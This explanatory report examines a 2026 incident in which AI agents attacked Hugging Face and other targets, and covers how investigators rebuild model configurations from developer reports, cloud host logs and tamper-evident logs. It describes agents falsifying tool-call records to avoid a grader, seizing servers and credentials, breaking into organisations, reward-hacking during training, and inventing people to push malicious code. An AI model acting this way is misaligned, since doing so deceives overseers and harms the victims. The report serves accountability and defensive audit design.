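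Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, since so many stopped together and none had mentioned a shared deadline. They don't know what it was, because the transcripts don't show why the agents stopped, and the investigators had no direct access to the OpenAI systems that might have recorded the reason. If a person or an automatic control stopped the agents, the records behind the independent account are missing an important event.

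Repairs can also remove evidence. On 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI replaced its Artifactory server, and the agents' earlier messages disappeared from the live system. OpenAI says it had preserved the old server's storage the day before, and its timeline includes files that agents wrote there as early as April. The older evidence therefore seems to have survived, but only because OpenAI had kept a copy.

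Even a complete set of transcripts can be too large for anyone to read. Many of the July transcripts are millions of tokens long, tokens being the short pieces of text that a model processes. The investigators left most of the analysis to AI agents, whose errors sometimes went unnoticed for some time. Anthropic began its review of 141,006 runs on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, so it must have relied heavily on automated searches. It gives no estimate of how many incidents such a search would miss.

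### Agents that alter their own records

A human intruder may delete the logs on a machine, but usually can't edit the investigator's notes. In July, the agents themselves produced the transcripts that investigators later used. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of these transcripts. Their figure of over 7% is a share of transcripts, not of commands. The agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. The investigators saw very little reasoning by the agents about deceiving people.

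OpenAI published a much more reassuring statement on the same day.

| | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Material | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July | Reviews of past training and evaluation runs |
| Finding | Over 7% of transcripts contain some false tool-call entries | No attempt it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see" |
| Still open | Subtler falsification that they did not notice | Attempts that OpenAI did not observe, and what those logs contain |

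The two statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI's graders and monitors read something other than the transcripts it gave the investigators, which contained the false entries. OpenAI may keep a second log that the agents could not interfere with, and its monitors may use that one. Its report doesn't describe such a log, but if one exists, it would be a better source than the transcripts.

OpenAI may also have meant only that no agent changed a log entry after the system had stored it. Neither report describes an agent succeeding at this, although Wijk and colleagues could not rule it out. A tool's reply can be false even if the system stores it accurately and nobody changes it later. The log was unaffected in that sense, but it did not show what had happened on the machine.

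This second explanation seems likelier because it fits both reports without assuming a log that neither mentions. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the ExploitGym grader did not read transcripts, so false entries could not have misled it. The monitors may still have been misled, and OpenAI could clear this up by publishing what its monitors saw in the runs behind a few of the 96 transcripts.

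False tool calls can hide which command an agent ran or which machine it contacted, but they don't change the checkpoint name or classifier setting, which the developer would normally record elsewhere. An investigator should still ask which systems the agents gained access to. On 19 July, agents obtained administrator control of a computing cluster in OpenAI's research environment and access tokens for several management systems. OpenAI does not report that they altered any configuration records there.

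The message board is a weaker record than the transcripts in one respect, because agents had taken over its server by 13 July and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts and found no successful deletions, and they think it unlikely that agents changed the board much. But nearly all of their transcripts come from 13 July or earlier, so the search would probably have missed any deletions in the following week. Tamper-evident logging is meant to reveal such changes, provided the agents cannot reach the log.

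### Models missing from the inventory

To say which models took part in an incident, a developer relies on a list of the models it was running. OpenAI's list was incomplete for at least a few days. OpenAI found the extra checkpoint on 29 July, at least six days after staff had reported that the whole family of research models had been shut down.

OpenAI calls this checkpoint "low-traffic", so it was probably still receiving requests. OpenAI doesn't say who was using it, or for what. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the checkpoint took part in the attack. But if Hugging Face had asked on 24 July whether the whole family was offline, OpenAI's staff would probably have mistakenly said yes.

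A developer's records can omit a model because researchers copy checkpoints, train new versions from them and give them names that only their own team understands. A search for heavy use will find the large experiments but may miss a model that answers a few requests a day. One remedy is to list the models in the stored weight files and those on the machines that serve models, then investigate every difference between the two lists.

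OpenAI's clean-up after the attack made later verification harder. The company moved the model family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. These were reasonable security measures, but an investigator who arrives now has to trust OpenAI's record of which file came from where, unless somebody hashed the files before the move.

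Anthropic's review covered the runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access". To list those runs, Anthropic had to know which ones could get online, and it had been wrong about that setting. It can't have relied only on the prompts, or it would have excluded the runs in which it found the incidents. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the list, so readers can't judge whether it left out any runs.

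### The case for self-reports

Developers' reports about themselves can be wrong in many ways, but even an imperfect account from OpenAI is more useful than a careful guess by someone who has never seen the settings. A victim can't see the agents' prompt or how a developer trained the model, so without the developer's report, outsiders would have very little information.

Developers have also disclosed things they could have kept quiet. Two of the three organisations that Claude models broke into had not noticed anything when Anthropic contacted them at the end of July. Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third. If Anthropic had said nothing, the victims might never have learned about the intrusions or who was responsible.

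OpenAI was similarly open about its training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and OpenAI's training process rewarded it. OpenAI also reports that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. These disclosures make OpenAI look worse, and nobody could have learned this information from logs at Hugging Face.

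Courts often give extra weight to a statement that goes against the speaker's own interest. The same approach is useful here for individual statements, but not for whole reports. Anthropic's admission that the network was open needs less checking than the claims that favour it. Anthropic also writes that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, and that its case differed from OpenAI's in several ways. These claims may be true, but they are the conclusions Anthropic would like readers to reach, and its report includes no test of the claim about safeguards.

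An admission against interest can still be mistaken. OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent the extra checkpoint it found on 29 July, so there is little doubt that it existed. But OpenAI's candour about that omission doesn't show that there were no others.

### An evaluator that chose its own settings

From 25 to 28 July, AI agents run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, attacked real people and organisations during a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks, and records 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human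 maintainer refused the code.

AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so it did not have to find out how they had reached the internet. It had also arranged for the developers' cyber classifiers to be switched off. When its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, the team running the test started reading the agent's activity within minutes. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. By contrast, Anthropic and Irregular had taken about three months to discover that their machines were online.

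Outsiders could also argue about AISI's choices, because it had stated them plainly. Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access, and thought the attacks were unsurprising given that access and the missing classifiers. AISI accepts that it should have reconsidered open internet access sooner as models became more capable. It doesn't sell the models, so it has less reason than a developer to play down what they did. But its description of its set-up is still a self-report, and it has a reputation to protect.

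AISI made configuration errors too. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way with correct instructions. The word "unprompted" in Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* is right in one sense, since AISI never told an agent to deceive anyone, but someone who read only the headline would not suspect that some of the prompts were wrong.

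During a long run, the prompt that AISI wrote was also only part of the text the agent worked from. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness periodically replaces the older part of a run with a summary, which is called compaction. According to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which reports retests of the model in simulated environments, these summaries contributed to the AISI incident. A mistake in a summary can affect what an agent does for hours after the summary replaces the original text. An investigator therefore needs every summary as well as the first prompt.

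Asking the model to explain itself is a poor substitute for configuration records. When researchers questioned models about their behaviour, Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications more often than any other model they compared. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from the results because it was too aware that it was in a simulation.

AISI also could not set every part of the configuration. It chose the task, the network access and the number of runs, but Anthropic and OpenAI had trained and supplied the models. AISI writes that the models, in the configurations it tested, are not commercially available. If a company using GPT-5.6 Sol wanted to know whether AISI had tested the same weights with only the classifiers removed, AISI would probably have to ask OpenAI.

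## What inference and cloud hosts log

Many companies use Claude or OpenAI's models through Amazon, Microsoft or Google. These hosts keep their own logs, which may include a record of the model's settings. The logs are mainly for billing, security and abuse detection, so they tend to describe the caller in more detail than the model.

### One request from caller to tool call

Suppose an agent uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models from many developers. The agent's harness sends a request with a model name, the system prompt, the conversation so far, a list of tools and the sampling settings. Bedrock can log this request in two places.

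CloudTrail, the audit log of Amazon Web Services (AWS), records ordinary model calls by default. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, an entry gives the caller's identity, the address the request came from, the client software, the time and the model. AWS's sample entry has no prompt or output. Those go into a separate invocation log, which is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Once a customer turns it on, it stores the full request and response in the customer's own account. Without it, CloudTrail can show that an account called a certain model at a certain second, but not which system prompt the call used.

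Bedrock accepts requests at two web addresses, `bedrock-runtime` and `bedrock-mantle`, and the defaults above apply only to `bedrock-runtime`. On `bedrock-mantle`, CloudTrail logs model calls only if the customer turns this on and pays for it, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*. The invocation log doesn't cover those calls. A company could therefore have complete logs for one agent and none for another that uses the same model.

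Even a complete log entry may not identify the checkpoint. AWS's sample entries include both a dated model name, `anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-20250514-v1:0`, and an undated one, `anthropic.claude-opus-4-7`. OpenAI also lists both kinds, such as `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23` and `gpt-5.6-sol`. A dated name probably refers to a snapshot, but an undated name could refer to either a snapshot or an alias. Google Cloud logs the model version in a separate field, but for its own Gemini models that field often contains only "default".

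OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has one field for the model that a program requested and another for the model that answered. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* gives `gpt-4-0613`, a dated version, as its example of an answering model. If a program asked for `gpt-4` and logged both fields, its log would show which version that alias referred to. But the customer's software copies the second name from the host's reply, so it is still the host's own claim. The provider's name is even less certain, because many hosts accept requests in OpenAI's format, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* warns that the provider in the log may differ from the actual one.

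OpenAI's chat API has had a field called `system_fingerprint`, a short code that is meant to change when OpenAI changes the system behind the model. Different codes on two calls would suggest that something had changed between them, but wouldn't show whether it was the weights, the serving software or something else.

The system prompt and sampling settings are part of the request body, so they survive only if the log keeps the whole body. Even then, a single entry can be incomplete. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes system messages that a customer can insert mid-conversation, so the prompt at the start of a run may not be the only one. It also describes threads, in which Anthropic's servers hold the conversation, system prompt and tools in memory and delete them within an hour of the last use. In OpenAI's format, a request can refer to an earlier response by its ID. An investigator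 may need every request in the chain to find out what input the model received.

Bedrock's configurable content filters are called guardrails. If the customer turns on the right CloudTrail events, an entry for a guardrail check gives the guardrail's ID and version, the verdict and the type of content it detected. AWS says these events cover guardrail checks during model calls, including checks that don't end in a block. If that is accurate, a model call without a matching entry is good evidence that no guardrail checked it, whereas an empty classifier log usually doesn't show whether the classifier ran.

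The entry is less informative when an organisation imposes guardrails on all its accounts. If the request doesn't specify a guardrail, the version field contains only `ENFORCED`. When several guardrails check the same text, the entry lists their findings without showing which guardrail made each one. AWS refers customers to a more detailed guardrail trace for that information, when one is available.

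Guardrails are also separate from a model developer's safety classifiers, so a guardrail entry could not have shown whether OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off in July. Bedrock's invocation log has no field for a developer's classifiers.

To run a command, a model returns a tool call, which is structured text with the tool's name and arguments. The customer's harness runs the tool and sends the result back in the next request. In an example from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, the model calls a weather tool for Paris and gets back "rainy, 57°F". A host that logs both requests has a good record of the call, but it received the weather report as text from the customer and would have logged a made-up report in the same way.

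Hosts have better evidence about tools that run on their own machines, but they do not keep it for long. Anthropic keeps data from its code-execution containers for up to 30 days, and OpenAI deletes the data in a hosted container when the container expires.

### Defaults and retention periods

The table compares the main services for ordinary customers without special agreements.

| Service | What it keeps by default | For how long | Who can read it | Evidence of a past filter setting |
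|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Caller, address, time and model on `bedrock-runtime`; some prompts and outputs for abuse detection | Customer's choice for its own logs; up to 30 days for abuse detection | The customer reads its own logs; AWS may review content for some models | Guardrail version, if the customer logged the checks |
| Azure OpenAI | Prompts and outputs, possibly only flagged samples | Up to 30 days | Authorised Microsoft staff, for flagged data | None in the prompts and outputs themselves |
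| Google Cloud | No request log for the customer unless it opts in | Customer's choice | The customer | Settings sent with the request, but no field for a filter version |
| OpenAI API | Prompts, outputs and classifier results | Up to 30 days | OpenAI | Classifier results, but the version only from OpenAI's internal records |
| Anthropic API | No conversation content for most models; all of it for the most capable | At least 30 days for those models; up to 2 years if flagged | Anthropic | Only Anthropic's internal records |

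What Amazon keeps for abuse detection depends on the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that Amazon keeps flagged traffic for most OpenAI models and all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. These rules have changed quickly. At Fable 5's launch in June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. AWS now states that it doesn't support sharing content with model providers, even for customers who still have the old setting. An investigator might therefore have had to ask Anthropic for the text from an incident in June, but Amazon for the text from a later one.

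The June rules could also split the records of one session between two companies. If a classifier declined a Fable 5 request and the customer used the fallback to Claude Opus 4.8, the rules for Opus applied to the answer, according to the June version of AWS's *Data retention*. Anthropic could then have had the declined request but not the answer the customer received.

Even an account's past retention settings can be hard to reconstruct. AWS's *GetAccountDataRetention* command returns only the current setting and the time of the last update. If someone turned retention off before an attack and back on afterwards, the command would show only the second change. CloudTrail logs Bedrock's management operations by default, so it is a better place to look for both changes or for a removed guardrail.

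On Azure, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models and holds the data. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Singh (2025) wrote that the service kept prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and that OpenAI could not read them. Microsoft Tech Community describes a narrower practice, in which Microsoft may capture a sample when its system flags a possible violation. If the second account is correct, Microsoft would have no text from an attack its system failed to flag.

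An older version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* says that reviewers retrieve flagged data by request ID, from secure workstations and with a manager's approval. An outsider who asks Microsoft for help should therefore supply request IDs if possible. Microsoft can modify the monitoring for approved customers, and then it stores none of their prompts or outputs. An answer on Microsoft's forum notes that customers cannot make this change themselves, so Microsoft should at least have a dated record of each exemption.

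Google customers can save money by logging only a fraction of their requests. If a customer logs 10% and an agent makes 20 calls during an attack, there is about an 88% chance that the log contains at least one of them. One logged call might be enough to show that the agent used the model, but not to reconstruct what it did. The log also leaves out request-response pairs larger than 10 MB, and a long agent run may well include some.

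It is less clear what Google shares with Anthropic. Google Cloud describes a "tamper-proof" log of prompts and responses that it can send to Anthropic in real time for certain models. Anthropic's documentation says the data it requires hosts to retain stays within the cloud provider's environment. One of the pages may be out of date, so an investigator would have to ask both companies which arrangement applied on the day of the incident.

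OpenAI's own API has the most useful defaults for questions about filters, because its abuse-monitoring logs can include classifier results as well as text. By default, Anthropic doesn't keep conversation content for most models. The exceptions, which it calls Covered Models, include Fable and Mythos 5 and their later versions. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, so the safeguards need a stored history.

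A 30-day log can expire before anyone discovers an incident. Anthropic discovered its April incidents in late July, weeks after a 30-day log of those runs would have expired. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, so a log with the same limit would have expired by 12 August, just before OpenAI gave the METR and Redwood investigators their larger set of transcripts. Hosts can keep data longer in some circumstances. OpenAI, for example, allows itself to do so when the law requires it or when it is reasonably necessary to protect others from harm. But before the data expires, someone has to tell the host which account to look at.

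### A sample record for one agent action

The following invented record combines Bedrock's logs for a single action, an agent's request to another company's platform for a list of files. In this example, the customer uses `bedrock-runtime` and has turned on every available log.

| Field | Value | Where the host got it |
|---|---|---|
| Time of request | 2 September 2026, 06:14:03 UTC | Observed |
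| Account and role | 111122223333, "agent-runner" | Observed, from the credentials |
| Source address | 192.0.2.44 | Observed |
| Client software | Boto3/1.34.0 | Copied from the customer |
| Requested model | `anthropic.claude-opus-4-7` | Copied from the customer |
| Weights behind that name | Not in the log | Supplied by the developer |
| System prompt | "You are in a simulation with no internet access" | Copied from the customer |
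| Temperature (a sampling setting) | 1.0 | Copied from the customer |
| Environment tag | "production" | Copied from the customer |
| Guardrail | `abcd1234efgh`, version 3 | Observed |
| Guardrail verdict | No intervention | Observed |
| Developer's classifiers | Not in the log | Unknown |
| Output | Tool call to fetch `platform.example/files` | Observed |
| Tool result, from the next request | "41 files found" | Copied from the customer |

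Some customer-supplied fields are stronger evidence than others. Bedrock passed the system prompt to the model, so the log is good evidence that the model received it. The log doesn't show that the prompt's statements were true, and in this example the agent evidently did have internet access.

The environment tag is much weaker evidence and deserves very little weight in judging whether a model was in evaluation mode, because it need not affect the model. AWS fills in every field of the invocation log except the optional tags, and its sample entry has a tag that reads "production". A customer could leave that tag in place while running a dangerous test, or put "evaluation" on an ordinary commercial agent.

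Tests run inside Bedrock's own evaluation tool are easier to recognise. AWS's *CloudTrail management events in model evaluation jobs* lists separate events for the model calls, the human reviews and the files that such a job uses. But if a tester calls the model in the normal way from a separate harness, the calls may look the same as commercial ones.

### Matching a host's records to a victim's logs

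Suppose the platform in the example logged a request for its file list at 06:14:09 UTC from 198.51.100.7. This address differs from the one in Bedrock's log, which is common because the harness and the tools can run on different machines. If the second address belongs to a compute host, the host can look up which customer was renting the machine. It needs the exact time because cloud providers reassign addresses.

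Once the investigators have identified a customer, they can search the inference host's records for that customer's accounts. The platform's log entry should fall after the model returned the tool call and before the harness sent the result back. In the example, a request to the model at 06:14:03, a file request at 06:14:09 and another request to the model at 06:14:10 would fit this sequence well.

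The timestamp in Bedrock's invocation log is the time of the call, while Google's is roughly the time the response came back. If a model spends two minutes reasoning, the two services' timestamps for the same kind of event would be about two minutes apart. Google also logs how long the response took, so an investigator can correct for this. For streamed responses, Bedrock adds a second CloudTrail entry when the response ends. This entry is useful for timing, but counting both entries as calls overstates the agent's activity.

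With enough events, timing alone can identify an account. Suppose an unrelated account calls a model at random, on average once every ten seconds, and the clocks agree to within two seconds. The chance that it has a call in the four-second window around one event is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. The chance that it matches all of ten well-separated events is about 1 in 66,000. If the host has 100,000 such accounts, one or two would still match by accident. With twenty events, an accidental match is very unlikely.

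Matching model calls to events by time fails when an account runs many agents at once. If 700 agents, about as many as attacked Hugging Face, each called a model every ten seconds, the account would make 70 calls a second, so there would be a call within a fraction of a second of any event on any platform. To connect one agent to one action, investigators would need distinctive text, such as an unusual file name, a stolen token or an error number that the platform generated. They can find this text only if somebody kept the prompts and outputs.

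Matching by time and address would have worked poorly on the July agents, because many of their requests came through public services and a script ran some of their commands without needing a model call for each one.

### Runs without a usable host log

A zero-retention agreement removes the text, which is the most useful evidence, but usually leaves some other records. OpenAI distinguishes customer content from system data, which includes account details, usage statistics and billing information, so it could probably show that an account was active on a given day. It is less clear whether the classifier results survive, because OpenAI describes them as metadata derived from customer content, but its zero-retention exclusion mentions only the content. Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for up to two years even when a customer has zero retention.

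A customer might also honestly tell an investigator that no record of a request exists when the host still has one. AWS warned in June that Amazon could keep data from a request for safety review even with storage turned off, and that the customer could not retrieve it.

Newer arrangements give the customer control of the text. In August, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for misuse across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity. The text either stays on the customer's infrastructure or goes to OpenAI encrypted with keys the customer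 holds. Anthropic has since announced a similar system, which stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

These systems benefit hospitals, banks and others with confidential data, but they also make an investigation depend on the customer's cooperation. That may work well if an agent went wrong by accident and the customer wants to know why. If the customer ran the attack on purpose, the attacker has the only readable copy of the prompts.

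A compute host can't supply the missing text if the harness on its machine calls a model elsewhere, because encryption hides the prompt and the model name. If an attacker runs an open model on the rented machine itself, there is no separate inference host with a log, and investigators would have to rely on what the operator logged or left on the disk.

A filter can also run at a different company from the model. For example, a customer might send each prompt to OpenAI's moderation service before passing it to a model on Bedrock. OpenAI's documentation lists no content retention for that service. The model's host would see only the prompts that passed, so the customer's log might be the only record that a filter was used or that somebody bypassed it.

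For the July case, the most important gap is in the coverage of internal tests. The retention rules above cover data that customers send to a commercial service, but the attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own research environment, and the public rules don't establish what OpenAI logs there. OpenAI's transcripts lacked times for individual actions. Bedrock would have logged those times by default for any customer who called a model through `bedrock-runtime`.

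### The minimum record

To answer the configuration question for a single call, a host would need to record at least the following:

- the start and end times, an ID for the request and the ID of any earlier request it continues
- the account, the credential it used and the source address
- the model name in the request and a hash of the weights that produced the answer, including after a fallback
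- hashes of the complete input and output, with a separate hash for the system prompt
- the sampling settings, the reasoning budget and the list of tools
- the version, status and verdict of each filter that the host controls, even if the filter was off or found nothing
- any exemption on the account
- whether the call ran in an internal test or in commercial service, taken from the serving system and not from a customer's tag

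None of the logging pages from Amazon and Google lists a hash of the weights. A hash would be the most useful field for resolving aliases, because it would still identify the original checkpoint after the alias had been reassigned to another. Even with that field, an investigator would need a training record from the developer that contains the same hash to find out whether the model had refusal training.

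The record doesn't require the host to keep any prompts. If a customer or a victim later produced a transcript, an investigator could hash it and compare the result with the record. Short prompts would need a random string added before hashing, as short configuration files do. Anthropic already does something similar. It briefly keeps hashes and estimated token counts for a feature that helps customers diagnose caching problems, and it offers the feature even to customers with zero retention.

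At one kilobyte per call, 1,200 agents that each called a model every ten seconds for five days would produce about 52 million records, or 52 gigabytes, which a host could afford to store for years. Anthropic keeps one log of customers' activity for six years, although a separate rule covers the text of their conversations.

To rule out other models, the host would have to record calls to every model it runs, including research models with only a few users. An outsider would also need some assurance that nobody had changed the entries, which tamper-evident logs can provide.

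## How logs are made tamper-evident

A host that records every useful setting could still edit an entry after an incident, before an investigator asks for the log. A tamper-evident log lets an outsider detect the edit, though it doesn't prevent it. The techniques are much older than AI agents, and websites have relied on them for years.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the logging software computes each entry's hash from that entry's text and the previous entry's hash. The table shows a log of four entries about a test run. The hashes are invented and only four characters long.

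| Entry | Original hash | Hash if entry two read "classifier: on" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. checkpoint: model-A | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. classifier: off | a90b | 3f62 |
| 3. network: closed | 58d4 | e117 |
| 4. run started | c2f0 | 09ab |

The software hashes the first entry and gets 7c1e. It hashes 7c1e together with the second entry, "classifier: off", to get a90b, then hashes a90b together with the third, "network: closed", and so on. Suppose someone later changes entry two to "classifier: on" and leaves the stored hashes alone. Anyone who recomputes the chain gets 3f62 for entry two, where the log has a90b. Replacing a90b with 3f62 creates a mismatch at entry three, whose stored hash was computed from a90b, and correcting that hash creates another mismatch at entry four.

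The log's keeper can get around this by recomputing every hash from entry two onwards. A laptop could do that for millions of entries in seconds, and the new chain would be valid. But it would end in 09ab instead of c2f0, so anyone who had received c2f0 before the edit would notice. If nobody outside the company had received it, the rewritten log would look just like an unedited one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorising AI agents' actions, acknowledges that its own chain has this limit and lets operators copy the latest hash to outside storage, where a single copy is enough to protect every earlier entry.

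*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) addresses the case where an intruder takes over the logging machine. An earlier version of the paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, explains the method. The machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each new entry, it uses the key to compute a code over the latest hash in the chain, then replaces the key with the key's own hash and erases the old key. Hash functions can't be run backwards, so an intruder who arrives at noon finds the noon key but can't work out the morning's keys or forge the morning's entries. The intruder can still delete those entries, but the trusted computer will detect the gap the next time it checks the log.

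This protects well against agents that break into their developer's systems, as OpenAI's did in July, but less well against the developer. A company that runs both computers has the first key and can forge the whole log. Even if an outsider ran the trusted computer, the company could secretly keep a copy of the first key that its own machine was supposed to erase.

### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a hash chain, a verifier must work through every later entry up to a hash they already trust. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that this might take 800 MB of data for a log of 80 million events. Their design, based on a Merkle tree, needed 3 KB.

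Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, also uses Merkle trees. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives the exact construction. The software hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. It adds different prefixes to entries and pairs before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

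For the four-entry log above, call the hashes of the entries a, b, c and d. Then

- g = hash(a, b)
- h = hash(c, d)
- the root, k = hash(g, h)

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. To prove that "classifier: off" is there, the keeper hands over that entry and the hashes a and h. The investigator hashes the entry to get b, combines a and b to get g, combines g and h, and compares the result with the root. The keeper doesn't have to disclose the other three entries. Doubling the length of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of about one million entries (2^20) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

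A consistency proof shows that an older log is the unchanged beginning of a newer one. Suppose the log grows from four entries to seven. The new tree has k on its left side and l, a hash of the three new entries, on its right, so the new root is hash(k, l). An investigator who kept k needs only l to check that the first four entries are unchanged. One hash is enough because those four entries fill the left side of the tree. An investigator who had instead kept the root from when the log had three entries would need four hashes. For a log of a million entries, the proof never needs more than 21.

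The proofs are useful only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach write that tampering cannot be detected in a log that nobody examines, and their design assumes at least one auditor who cannot be corrupted. Computing load is not a good reason to avoid keeping such a log. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, using 2009 hardware, while 1,200 agents that each call a model every ten seconds produce only 120 a second.

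### Timestamps, witnesses and SCITT

Both kinds of proof depend on a root that the log's keeper can't change. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if a company that runs AI agents also runs the log, outsiders still have to trust the company.

One remedy is a trusted timestamp. The company sends a root to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs both without seeing the log. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for sealing records of AI agents' runs, attaches such a timestamp in the standard RFC 3161 format. The timestamp is good evidence that the root existed by a certain time. But a company could get timestamps for two contradictory logs and later produce whichever suited it, unless the authority also published a list of everything it had signed.

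A witness is an independent organisation that does more than a timestamping authority, because it keeps each root it receives and requires a consistency proof before accepting the next. Schneier and Kelsey describe a simple version in which each machine that keeps a log sends its latest hash to others, which record it in their own logs. Two AI developers could do the same by sending each other a 32-byte hash every day. Neither could then rewrite last month's entries without contradicting the other's log, unless the two colluded.

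The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, now has a general standard for registering signed statements. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called SCITT. An issuer signs a statement about a product, such as a list of its components, and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and whether the statement meets its admission rules, adds the statement to an append-only log, and returns a receipt, a signed proof that the log contains the statement. Anyone who trusts the service's key can check the receipt without contacting the service.

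Birkholz and colleagues focus on software supply chains but allow for others. A model checkpoint would fit well, since it is a file that one company produces and others may run. If a statement is too sensitive to send, the issuer can register only its hash. The issuer can also register the same statement with several services, so outsiders don't have to agree on one. Each service records when it registered the statement, which is better evidence than a date the issuer wrote.

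### Split views

A log's keeper can also show different logs to different readers. For instance, a developer could show its insurer a log with "classifier: off" and show a regulator a log with "classifier: on". Each log would have its own root and valid proofs, and neither reader could discover the deception alone.

Certificate Transparency has not fully solved this problem. Laurie and colleagues write that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. Users could detect a split by comparing the signed roots they have received, a technique called gossip, but the standard doesn't specify how to compare them. Crosby and Wallach suggest either gossip or a single public place where the keeper publishes every root.

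Gossip should be easier for AI developers' logs than for websites, because they would have far fewer readers. The insurer and the regulator could email each other the latest root once a week. If they held different signed roots for logs of the same length, they would have proof, hard for the developer to deny, that it had kept two versions. To compare roots from different dates, they would need a consistency proof from the developer, and its failure to produce one would be strong evidence of tampering. However, a victim such as Hugging Face would probably have no earlier root and would depend on someone else having kept one.

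A public blockchain provides a single public place to publish roots. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a system that records AI agents' actions and regularly writes a root to a public blockchain. They think this is worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on a neutral intermediary beforehand. If they have, a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler. Attacks by AI agents give some reason to use a blockchain, because a developer can't know in advance whose systems its agents will break into, and so can't agree on an intermediary with the victim. But the victim would still have to find out which blockchain account belonged to the developer and get the entries themselves from the developer. If a regulator named one or two acceptable logs, the blockchain would be largely unnecessary.

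### Committing to a configuration before a run

With these tools, a developer can commit to a model's settings before anything goes wrong, without publishing them:

1. Before the run, the developer writes a manifest with the run's ID, hashes of the checkpoint, system prompt and harness, the version and status of each filter, the network setting, and whether the run is a test.
2. It adds a long random string, called a salt, and hashes the manifest and salt together.
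3. It signs the hash and registers it with an outside log, which returns a dated receipt.
4. It stores the manifest and salt privately and starts the run.
5. If an incident occurs, it gives the manifest, salt and receipt to an investigator, who recomputes the hash and compares it with the registered one.

The salt protects trade secrets by stopping a competitor from hashing every likely manifest to find the one that matches. A developer can also disclose one setting and keep the others secret, even from the investigator, by hashing each field with its own salt and making the results the leaves of a small Merkle tree. The investigator then gets "classifier: off", that field's salt and an inclusion proof, but learns nothing about the prompt. The salts must be new for every run, or someone who has seen one disclosed setting could recognise it in other runs.

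Even salted hashes reveal when and how often a developer registers something. Birkholz and colleagues warn that such metadata can show the order in which a company built and signed its products. To hide the number of its test runs, a developer could collect an hour's manifests in one Merkle tree and register only the root.

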